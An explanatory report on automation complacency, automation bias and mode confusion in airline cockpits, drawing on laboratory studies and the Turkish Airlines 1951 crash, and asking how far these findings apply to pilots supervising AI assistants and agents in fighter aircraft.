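# Automation complacency and mode confusion in airline cockpits: what the evidence says about AI assistants for fighter pilots

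## Airline automation and AI advice in combat aircraft

Since the early 1980s, airliners have carried computers that can fly most of a route, from shortly after take-off until the landing. Pilots set up these computers, monitor them, and take over when something goes wrong. Researchers and accident investigators have studied this arrangement for about as long as it has existed, and they have found that pilots are not especially good at their part in it. Pilots overlook failures that set off no alarm, follow faulty guidance, and misjudge what an autopilot is about to do. Air forces are now flight-testing artificial intelligence (AI) in fighter aircraft, some of which advises the pilot and some of which flies the aircraft. People often cite the airline record as a warning about both uses, but how far it applies depends on what the equipment does in each kind of cockpit.

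### The airliner

By the mid-1970s the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls, according to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from CASA, Australia's aviation regulator. Designers responded by moving the information onto screens. The early screens were small cathode ray tubes called "glass" instruments, which gave the glass cockpit its name. The term now means an airliner flight deck with computer-driven displays, a flight management computer and an autopilot with several modes. Each pilot has two main screens. The primary flight display shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and height, and the navigation display shows weather, terrain and other traffic on a moving map.

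An ordinary descent uses all of this equipment. Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet towards an airport near sea level. With its engines at idle, a jet covers roughly three nautical miles for every thousand feet it descends, so it has to start down about 105 nautical miles out (35 × 3), and a little earlier to leave room to slow down. The flight management computer calculates the starting point more exactly from the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds, and marks it on the map.

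The controller clears the flight to descend to 10,000 feet, and a pilot sets that altitude on the panel below the windscreen. When the aircraft reaches the marked point, the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, reduces the engines to idle. The autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, lowers the nose to hold the computed path. If the pilots do nothing more, the aircraft will descend along that path and level off at 10,000 feet.

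Air traffic controllers seldom let an aircraft fly its stored route without changes. One may ask for a different heading and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot turns a knob and presses a button or two, and the autopilot stops following the stored route, although the map still shows it. The pilot has changed the mode, the setting that determines what an automated system does with a given input. For example, the same 250 knots in the speed window has different effects in two descent modes. In one common mode, the engines stay at idle and the autopilot holds 250 knots by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of descent varies. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses the nose to hold the rate of descent, and the autothrottle controls the speed. If the pilot has selected a steeper descent than the aircraft can manage at idle, the autothrottle cannot reduce thrust any further,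 and the speed can rise above 250 knots.

The pilots can see which modes are active on a strip along the top of the primary flight display, which has one short label each for thrust, direction and vertical path. Pilots cause many of the mode changes, but others happen automatically. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, the vertical mode switches first to one that gradually levels the aircraft off, then to one that holds its altitude. On many aircraft types, the only sign of a switch is a new label with a box around it, and the box disappears after several seconds.

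The same display carries the flight director, a pair of bars that show which pitch and roll to fly. With the autopilot on, the bars show roughly what the autopilot is already doing. Lower down, once the aircraft has picked up the radio beams that lead to the runway, the pilot usually switches the autopilot off and lands by hand, keeping the aircraft symbol centred on the bars. If the bars are wrong, a pilot who follows them perfectly will smoothly fly the wrong path.

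Airlines divide this work between two people. The pilot flying manages the path and speed, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to the controllers, reads the checklists and watches both the aircraft and the other pilot. At many airlines the pilot flying reads each mode change aloud and the pilot monitoring confirms it. They also cross-check the automation against an independent source, such as the three-miles-per-thousand-feet rule, which any pilot can apply in a few seconds. With the autopilot on, however, the pilot flying is mostly monitoring too. CASA describes humans as "notoriously unreliable at monitoring systems" and adds that many automated systems require them to do exactly that.

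### The fighter

A fighter pilot is usually alone in the aircraft. The closest equivalent to a monitoring colleague is the air battle manager, an officer on the ground or in a radar aircraft who watches the sensor feeds and tells several pilots at once where the enemy is and where to go. A combat AI assistant is software that takes over part of the air battle manager's or the pilot's work. It assesses threats, recommends actions, or flies an aircraft under the pilot's supervision.

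In August 2025, American F-16, F/A-18 and F-35 pilots tried Starsage, an advisory assistant made by Raft. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* gives the most detailed account. The pilots checked in with Starsage as they would with a battle manager. The software compared their reports with a simulated sensor feed and the air tasking order, which assigns the day's missions, and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to proceed. When the pilots later asked for a threat assessment, Starsage gave a "picture call", a brief description of how the enemy aircraft are grouped, and reported a single group of five. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and the pilots could ask Starsage to bring that person in.

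Shubhi Mishra, Raft's chief executive, told Fox News that the system cuts decision times from minutes to seconds, improves accuracy and gives each pilot a dedicated agent, whereas human managers must divide their attention among several pilots. Raft is selling the system, and these claims came without an error rate. Because the feed was simulated, it is also unclear how Starsage would handle radar data that are late, missing or false. Raft had earlier reported an exercise in which the software, modelled on the decision patterns of human battle managers, answered a live request from a crew member over poor audio and spoke with live pilots through a simulation network. The exercise is evidence that pilots and the software can understand each other over a radio, but it provides little evidence about whether pilots should trust what the software tells them. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking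 directions from AI for the first time* (2025) raised a different concern, that faster decisions might displace strategic judgment.

The AI in the Have Remy project flew the aircraft rather than advising the pilot. Lockheed Martin made the project public in February 2026, but the flights took place in autumn 2025, according to Aerospace America, which interviewed the participants. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, to train software agents to dodge missiles. The agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations, on the theory that real flight would fall within the range of conditions covered in training. Lockheed built dozens of agents, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt as a test aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical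 AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points.

On each run the two crew members took off by hand, picked a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft against a simulated missile until it had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew took the controls back. A fighter pilot would recognise most of the manoeuvres, but in one case the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Some scenarios offered no escape; the participants told Aerospace America that they were testing whether skills the agents learned in simulation would transfer to a real aircraft, and they agreed that the skills did.

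The head of Skunk Works said in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) that a warning came in and the pilot "didn't have to do anything". This is true of the seconds after the crew pressed "go", but they had chosen the scenario and knew that a missile was coming. Have Remy shows that an agent can fly the evasion, but it provides almost no evidence about how a surprised pilot would supervise one. The odd left turn suggests that this could be hard. A pilot who sees an airliner's autopilot do something strange has good reason to suspect a fault, but a strange manoeuvre from one of these agents might be a fault or a better way of dodging the missile.

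The X-62A has since begun using real sensors. In eight flights announced in August 2026, an AI agent carried out 27 intercepts of a live target, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the targeting information came from a Legion pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their heat.

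Sweden's Saab and the German company Helsing have tested a system that both flies the aircraft and advises the pilot. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, they flew Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, three times in a Gripen E, a fighter already in production. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes the third flight, against a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft using data from its sensors and then, as Saab (2025) put it, "cued the pilot to fire". The weapons were simulated. Both sides had support from a radar aircraft, but in some scenarios the testers cut off command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. A safety pilot was ready to take over, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025,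 and the lessons are meant to inform Sweden's choice of a future combat aircraft, due by 2031.

A pilot may also have to supervise aircraft other than their own. Hodges (2025) reported in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in a training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Valkyrie is an uncrewed, autonomous combat aircraft that serves as a wingman and takes direction from the pilot of a crewed fighter. Such aircraft are called Collaborative Combat Aircraft in the US programme to buy them in large numbers.

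Europe's two large fighter programmes have less to show because neither has produced a fighter. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was meant to link a crewed jet to drones through a secure network called the "combat cloud". France and Germany gave up on the jet in June 2026 after months of deadlock, though Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that the remaining parts might keep the FCAS name. Airbus and seven other companies soon formed a group to build a replacement, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. In late October, Germany was still deciding whether to develop a new aircraft with Sweden and Spain or join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the British, Italian and Japanese project, according to Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026). Days later, Airbus's chief executive said the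 company could also join GCAP, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026).

GCAP is active and well funded. In July 2026 the three governments gave Edgewing, the joint company designing the aircraft, an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion. Part of the money is for finishing the concept phase, and delivery is planned for 2035 (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Edgewing says the fighter will have AI support for its pilot and will direct drones (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*), but so far these are only specifications.

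None of these demonstrations was designed to compare the same pilots with and without the AI, which is needed to show how it changes their behaviour. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes a more modest trial that did make this comparison. In it, 24 pilots from the Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, once without an assistant and once with one on an iPad that searched the manuals for them. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026.

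### Four stages, two kinds of display

"Automation" is too broad a term to be useful here. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), still the usual starting point, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out.

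| Stage | Airliner | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Weather radar scanning the sky ahead | Infrared pod on the X-62A finding a target |
| Analysing it | Flight management computer predicting where to start down | Starsage sorting aircraft into a picture call |
| Choosing an action | Flight director computing a pitch and roll | Centaur cueing the pilot to fire |
| Carrying it out | Autopilot and autothrottle | Have Remy agent flying the evasion |

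Most real systems span several rows. The Have Remy agents both chose and flew their manoeuvres, and Centaur flew the aircraft before it gave the cue. The degree of automation also varies within a stage, and the 2000 paper gives a ten-step scale for the choice of action. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. Centaur's cue sits near the middle because the pilot still had to fire. The Have Remy agents were well above that once the crew had pressed "go", although the crew could take the aircraft back.

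Such a system gives the pilot information in two forms. A status display describes the situation, and a command display gives an instruction. An airliner's collision-avoidance system does both, announcing "Traffic" when another aircraft is getting close and "Climb" when it is too close. The flight director is a command display and the moving map is a status display. The two Starsage outputs that Fox News describes, the confirmation that enough aircraft were up and the picture call, are both status reports, so the headlines saying that pilots "took directions" were slightly inaccurate. Centaur's cue to fire is a command. The distinction matters because a pilot can obey a command without assessing the situation behind it, and experimenters have tested whether a wrong command does more damage than a wrong status report.

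Researchers have given names to four ways in which a pilot's dealings with such systems go wrong:

- Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the cost of a missed failure warrant.
- An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the automation did not point it out.
- A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or against other available evidence.
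- Mode confusion is believing the system is in one mode when it is in another, or misjudging what the current mode will do.

All four errors are easy to imagine in a fighter. Starsage might report five aircraft when there are seven, and the pilot might never look for the other two. Centaur might give the cue to fire on the wrong aircraft, and the pilot might fire. But the airline evidence comes from crews of two, who mostly have minutes to act and whose equipment nobody is trying to fool, and some of the errors depend on those conditions more than others. Complacency depends on how often the system fails and how serious the consequences of missing a failure are, and combat changes both. A commission error requires an instruction, which a picture call does not contain. Mode confusion depends more on how many modes the designers built, and whether the system changes them by itself, than on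 whether the aircraft is in combat. Depending on what produced it, an airline finding might therefore hold unchanged, more weakly, or not at all for a fighter pilot who is alone, short of time, and taking advice from an AI.

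## Complacency: checking less when automation rarely fails

When NASA began classifying reports of aircraft incidents in the 1970s, its coding manual defined complacency as "self-satisfaction" that leads a pilot to assume, without good reason, that all is well with the aircraft. That definition describes a state of mind, which flight recorders don't capture, and later researchers have mostly preferred to define complacency by what people do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, finds broad agreement on three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The standard is the difficult part, and many experimenters have worked without one, counting a missed or slow detection as complacency.

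Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always determine how often a pilot checks the automation. A captain who trusts an autopilot completely may still look at the airspeed every few seconds because a crash would be disastrous, and a captain who distrusts it may be too busy to look. Trust and checking are still related, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people who reported more trust monitored less effectively.

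Boredom and fatigue also differ from complacency. People who watch for rare signals get worse at spotting them as time passes, with or without a machine's help, and their thoughts drift. Complacency is supposed to depend on how reliable the automation is, but mind wandering did not in the experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018). Fatigue should make a pilot worse at everything, including tasks that aren't automated.

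### The experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. Its two experiments tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes in detail the larger experiment, which tested 24 adults.

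Each participant had three tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, with pumps that occasionally stopped working. In the third task, they monitored four meters showing temperatures and pressures. The pointers always wobbled a little, but in a malfunction, a pointer shifted and wobbled around the wrong place. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes.

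Software handled most of the malfunctions. When it detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the meter reset. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

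The experimenters varied how often the software failed. For half of the participants, its reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for some of them, leaving two for the person to catch, and nine (56.25 per cent) for the others, leaving seven. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over the experiment, the two halves therefore had the same number of failures to catch.

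The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more failures, and the gap widened. After 40 minutes that group was catching more than 80 per cent, while the constant-reliability group stayed at a low level. According to the 1993 paper, detection under constant reliability became substantially worse at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the larger experiment, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

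Several features of the result count against simpler explanations. The variable-reliability group detected more failures without responding more slowly or doing worse at tracking or fuel management. Fatigue should have affected both groups, since both worked for the same two hours. When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. If boredom were the cause, removing the other tasks should have made detection worse, because watching four meters alone must be duller than watching them while flying and pumping fuel.

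One finding doesn't fit the usual summary of this research, that people stop checking machines that rarely fail. Among the people with constant reliability, those whose software missed seven malfunctions in 16 did no better than those whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They were still surprised that the level of reliability made no difference. Later work has not generally supported this finding. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, and one in which people caught more failures as reliability fell, although even at low reliability they caught fewer than people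 doing the whole job by hand. The original comparison split 12 people between two levels, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Where the attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency by how people divide their attention. Manual tasks need constant attention. For example, a target drifts off centre as soon as the person with the joystick neglects it. An automated task needs no attention while the automation works, so people attend to the manual tasks instead, and each uneventful minute gives them more reason to keep doing so. This explains why the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task and nothing else competed for attention. It also means that a complacent operator may be working very hard on the manual tasks.

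Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. If their account is right, this is expected, because practice with a reliable system mostly adds time in which nothing goes wrong. The participants whose automation varied in reliability practised for as long as the others and caught most of the failures, so the content of practice seems to matter more than the amount.

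A system that misses one malfunction in eight would never get into an airliner. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), a study run mainly at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested automation with reliability closer to that of real equipment. In the study, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of the participants noticed the miss, while 67 per cent noticed the false alarm. The difference makes sense, since a false alarm draws people's attention to the place where they can see the error, and a miss gives them no such cue.

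The effect on trust is more worrying. People who noticed a failure trusted the system less afterwards, as they should have, but those who missed it trusted the system more because they thought it had kept working without error. Failing to check can therefore become a self-sustaining habit, because people who check less see fewer failures and so think the system is more reliable.

Foroughi and colleagues also tracked people's eyes, and those who caught the failures had looked at the central sensor feed for longer and returned to it more often. This fits the attention account but does not show that the extra looking caused the detections. The people who missed the failures did not necessarily look too little. With two failures in 40 minutes and no comparison group using worse automation, the experiment shows that people often miss rare failures, which would also happen if they were monitoring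 sensibly.

### When a check is worth making

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can only check each from time to time, so even someone who checks them in the best possible way will miss some signals. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than they should have.

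Suppose a participant in the 1993 experiment looks at the meters once every 20 seconds. Each malfunction that the software misses lasts ten seconds, so the participant will see only about half of them. The 50 per cent detection rate then reflects how often the participant looked, but whether that was often enough depends on how serious a miss is and what the participant would have to neglect to look more often.

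A short calculation makes the standard explicit. Let p be the probability that the automation has failed, d the chance that a check catches the failure, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking, with L and c in the same units. A pilot who does not check can expect to lose:

p × L

A pilot who checks pays c for certain, and still suffers the loss whenever there is a failure and the check does not catch it:

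c + p × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves p × d × L − c, so checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c.

Suppose a check catches nine failures in ten (d = 0.9), and the harm from a missed failure is 500 times as great as the effort of a check (L = 500, c = 1). If the automation fails once in 1,000 times, a check prevents an expected harm of 0.001 × 0.9 × 500 = 0.45, which is less than the effort it takes. If the automation fails once in 100 times, a check prevents an expected harm of 4.5 and is worth making. The break-even point is a failure rate of one in 450.

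A pilot may be right to stop checking a system once its makers have improved it from one failure in 100 uses to one in 1,000, but the improvement then saves effort without making uncaught failures any rarer. A pilot who checks the older system and misses a tenth of its failures has one uncaught failure in every 1,000 uses. The rate is the same for the improved system, because the pilot no longer checks it and misses every failure. Every accident with the improved system will also involve a pilot who was not checking, so an investigator who looks only at accidents will find complacency in each.

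The formula ignores the harm done when a pilot checks a working system and wrongly concludes that it has failed. It also treats p as fixed, although the chance of an unnoticed failure grows with the time since the last check. If failures occur about once in 1,000 minutes, p passes the break-even point of one in 450 after a little over two minutes, so with the values above, another check is worthwhile only after that long. Checking at intervals is therefore reasonable, and complacency means leaving the intervals too long.

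In the 1993 experiment, the failure rates were known exactly, but the experimenters never told participants how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a tracking error, so nobody can say what the right rate of checking was. The variable group provides a partial answer. Its members caught far more failures and did no worse at the other tasks, so the extra checking seems to have barely affected those tasks. If so, it was worthwhile almost regardless of how much a missed malfunction mattered. But this inference relies on finding no difference between small groups, and a small decline in performance might not have shown up.

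*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimal pattern of looking for a similar simulation. In this model, the best pattern does not depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others, as complacency would predict. But these people became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. This seriously challenges the idea that people gradually become complacent when automation is reliable. It is less of a challenge to the definition used here, which counts checking too seldom as complacency even in someone whose monitoring is improving.

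Economists have reached a similar view of rare events. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents a model to explain why financial crises and the Fukushima accident caught people unprepared. In the model, people plan ahead but can process only a limited amount of information. They end up unprepared for improbable situations, and for situations in which the right action is largely unrelated to the right action in normal times.

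All of this assumes that somebody knows p and L. A system's designer may have a good estimate of how often it fails, but its user has to learn this from experience, which provides very little evidence when failures are rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review, notes that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that under a heavy workload people may also stop tracking the automation's performance and fall back on an earlier judgement, though its single-task experiment did not test this. So to call a pilot complacent, we need to know the failure rate and the loss, and have some reason to think the pilot could have known them too.

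### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The trouble began with a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. The left of the plane's two radio altimeters read minus eight feet while the plane was still thousands of feet up, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

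The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, while the active autopilot used the right one, which was working. Controllers had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway, so the crew had to descend steeply while slowing down. When they selected the descent, the autothrottle switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing and pulled the engines back to idle. To stay on the glide path, the autopilot had to keep raising the nose as the speed fell.

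About 100 seconds passed between the start of this descent and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose their lift. The signs of trouble appeared in this order:

| Seconds into the descent | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| About 2 | The autothrottle's mode label changed to "RETARD" |
| About 60 | The engines stayed at idle after the crew set the flaps for landing, when thrust would normally increase |
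| About 75 | The speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected |
| About 85 | The nose began to rise beyond its usual angle for an approach |
| About 90 | The box around the speed turned amber and flashed |
| About 100 | The stick shaker went off, 460 feet above the ground |

The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but the captain then took over the controls. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. It took nine seconds before the crew applied full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

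This looks like a textbook case of complacency, and the conditions from the laboratory were present. The investigators found no signs of fatigue, but the crew had a great deal to do. The captain was training the first officer, who was new to airline flying, and they were late with the landing checklist. They spent nine seconds of the checklist on the lever that arms the speed brakes. The third pilot was there to catch what the other two overlooked, but he was passing messages to and from the cabin. When the captain called out "500 feet", the speed was about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value. The primary flight display shows height and speed side by side.

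Under the checking condition, the crew had little reason to look at the airspeed for the first 75 seconds. The speed was falling as they wanted, so a glance would have caught very little (d was close to zero). Only the mode label pointed clearly to the fault, and pilots often fail to look at such labels, a problem that belongs under mode confusion. After 75 seconds, a glance would have taken about a second and revealed the danger. If a crash is a million times as bad as losing that second, and d is 0.9, looking is worthwhile when the chance of a dangerous loss of speed, from any cause, is greater than about one in 900,000. It is hard to believe that anyone would put the chance lower than that on a busy approach, so the crew should have looked.

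It is less certain that the lapse amounts to complacency. Three people with other jobs to do didn't look for about 25 seconds, which is weak evidence about how often they usually looked, and the Dutch Safety Board said it was not clear why they failed to notice. The captain's earlier decision to continue the approach was a clearer fault, because Turkish Airlines required crews to abandon an approach in poor visibility if the aircraft was not settled and the checklist finished by 1,000 feet. That rule leaves pilots free to monitor the rest of the descent, which lowers c when L is highest.

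The crew knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter, because it had set off false landing-gear warnings and the third pilot had remarked on the failure. A pilot who learns that part of a system is faulty should raise their estimate of p for everything that depends on it. But these pilots had not learned from any manual or training course that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter, so they had no reason to start watching the autothrottle more closely.

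Even with hindsight, p is hard to estimate. Airlines reported two cases in 2008 in which a false height had triggered the landing mode on this family of aircraft, or about one in four million flight hours (the total was 7.98 million). Yet the accident aircraft's own data showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months. Its flight recorder showed that the landing mode had come on too early in two of the nine flights before the accident. Both crews had dealt with the problem, and neither had written it down. The fault therefore seems extremely rare based on the airlines' reports, but likely to occur every week based on the aircraft's own data. Boeing had considered earlier cases and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to notice in time.

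Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, treated the crash as an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. He traced it to training that gave pilots a false picture of the system. He sharply criticized the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in effect told crews to "stare harder" at their instruments and would "leave a single failure pathway in place". Comparing the two altimeters would remove that pathway, and newer 737s already did this. Their autothrottle software would enter the landing mode only if the two heights were within 20 feet of each other. The software did not work with the older type of autothrottle on about 1,200 aircraft, including the one that crashed.

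### The same conditions in a fighter

Research suggests that complacency develops when automation is highly and consistently reliable, other tasks compete for the person's attention, and the person has had time to get used to the arrangement. A fighter pilot has many competing tasks. The pilot, usually alone, flies, talks on the radio, manages sensors and weapons, and may also direct uncrewed wingmen.

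Exposure is also likely, though it will be intermittent. In the laboratory, the effect appeared after about 20 minutes of continuous use. An assistant like Starsage speaks only now and then, but a pilot who trains with it for months will still hear it give hundreds of correct picture calls.

Steady reliability is the condition that may not hold, because an opponent who tries to deceive the assistant can make its reliability vary. Peacetime training, however, with familiar airspace, familiar opponents and a simulated sensor feed, could easily make the assistant look steadily reliable over a long period. Pilots would then go to war in roughly the same position as the participants whose automation the experimenters switched off for the last 20 minutes. Those participants improved once the automation stopped working, but they never caught up with those who had seen its reliability vary. An air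 force could try to prepare its pilots better by making the assistant fail at irregular intervals during training, although the experiment behind that idea used meters on a desktop screen.

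## Omission and commission errors

Complacency does harm only when the automation fails. The pilot may then make an omission error, by not responding to a problem because the automation did not announce it, or a commission error, by following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Complacency is only one possible cause of omission errors. Even a pilot who checks often enough will sometimes make one. The Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam did not respond to their falling airspeed when nothing had yet alerted them to it. That looks like an omission error, but it is uncertain whether complacency caused it.

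The definition also requires the automation to have caused the lapse. A pilot who would have missed the problem in an aircraft without automation does not meet the definition. People overlook things without automation too, so to show that it caused a lapse, an experimenter has to compare people who have it with people who don't.

Following a bad automated instruction is a commission error only if evidence against the instruction was available, whether or not the pilot looked at it. Suppose a collision-avoidance system instructs a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that is hidden in cloud and missing from every display. A pilot who climbs has not made a commission error, and training in cross-checking would not have helped, because the pilot had no way to discover that the instruction was wrong.

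Both errors are forms of automation bias, which means using an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996, according to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues for the US Army. Mosier and Skitka also ran most of the early experiments.

### The engine fire that wasn't there

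In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published a simulator study in which professional glass-cockpit pilots could make both omission and commission errors. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, pilots in the group's trials flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine warning display falsely reported a fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

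Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' own answers show that they knew the right policy but didn't follow it when they shut down the engine. Ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing a healthy engine, but their answers rule this out as the pilots' own justification for the shutdown. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent commission errors by teaching pilots the policy.

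Mosier's later account of the research, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), reports that pilots in the 1998 study and a 2001 follow-up "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire, and used them to justify the shutdown. None of those indicators had been present. Mosier called this phantom memory and thought that experience might contribute to it, since experienced pilots know what a fire looks like on the instruments and may see what they expect to see. Phantom memory also makes these errors hard to study after a real incident, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked the other instruments may not have done so.

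The fire scenario has limits. One false alarm per flight is weak evidence of how often a given pilot would obey one, and shutting down a good engine in a simulator puts nobody in danger. The scenario also does not show what the same pilots would have done with less automation. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that did compare levels of automation. In that study, 25 per cent of the pilots who used paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75 per cent of the crews whose equipment sensed the condition of the engines automatically.

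### Eighty students, with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the most direct test of whether automation causes omission errors. The researchers gave one group of students a computer aid for a simulated flight, gave another group no aid, and counted each group's errors. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

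The 80 participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, much as in the complacency experiments. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. If one gauge went into its red zone, they pressed the button for that gauge, and if three went red at the same time, they pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the participant did not respond. Each participant faced 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes.

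Half of the participants had the computer aid, which announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. For example, it might call for the wrong button when three gauges had gone red. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right. So evidence on the screen, which the participants knew was reliable, contradicted every wrong instruction.

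On the six events that the aid did not announce, people with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41 per cent. People without it missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3 per cent. On the six wrong instructions, people with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92, or 65 per cent. Only one participant disobeyed all six, and 23 per cent obeyed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's report states that the aided group was 65 per cent accurate on the unannounced events, but the report's own averages give 59 per cent.)

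The 3 per cent figure makes the unaided group look more vigilant than it was. On the six critical events, the experimenters counted any response, even pressing the wrong button, as evidence that the participant had noticed. On the ordinary events, only a correct response counted, and the unaided group scored about 82 per cent. The comparison between the groups is still fair because the experimenters scored both the same way.

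The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole experiment the aided group did better, as the average numbers of correct responses show (the middle row comes from subtracting the first row from the third):

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
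| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

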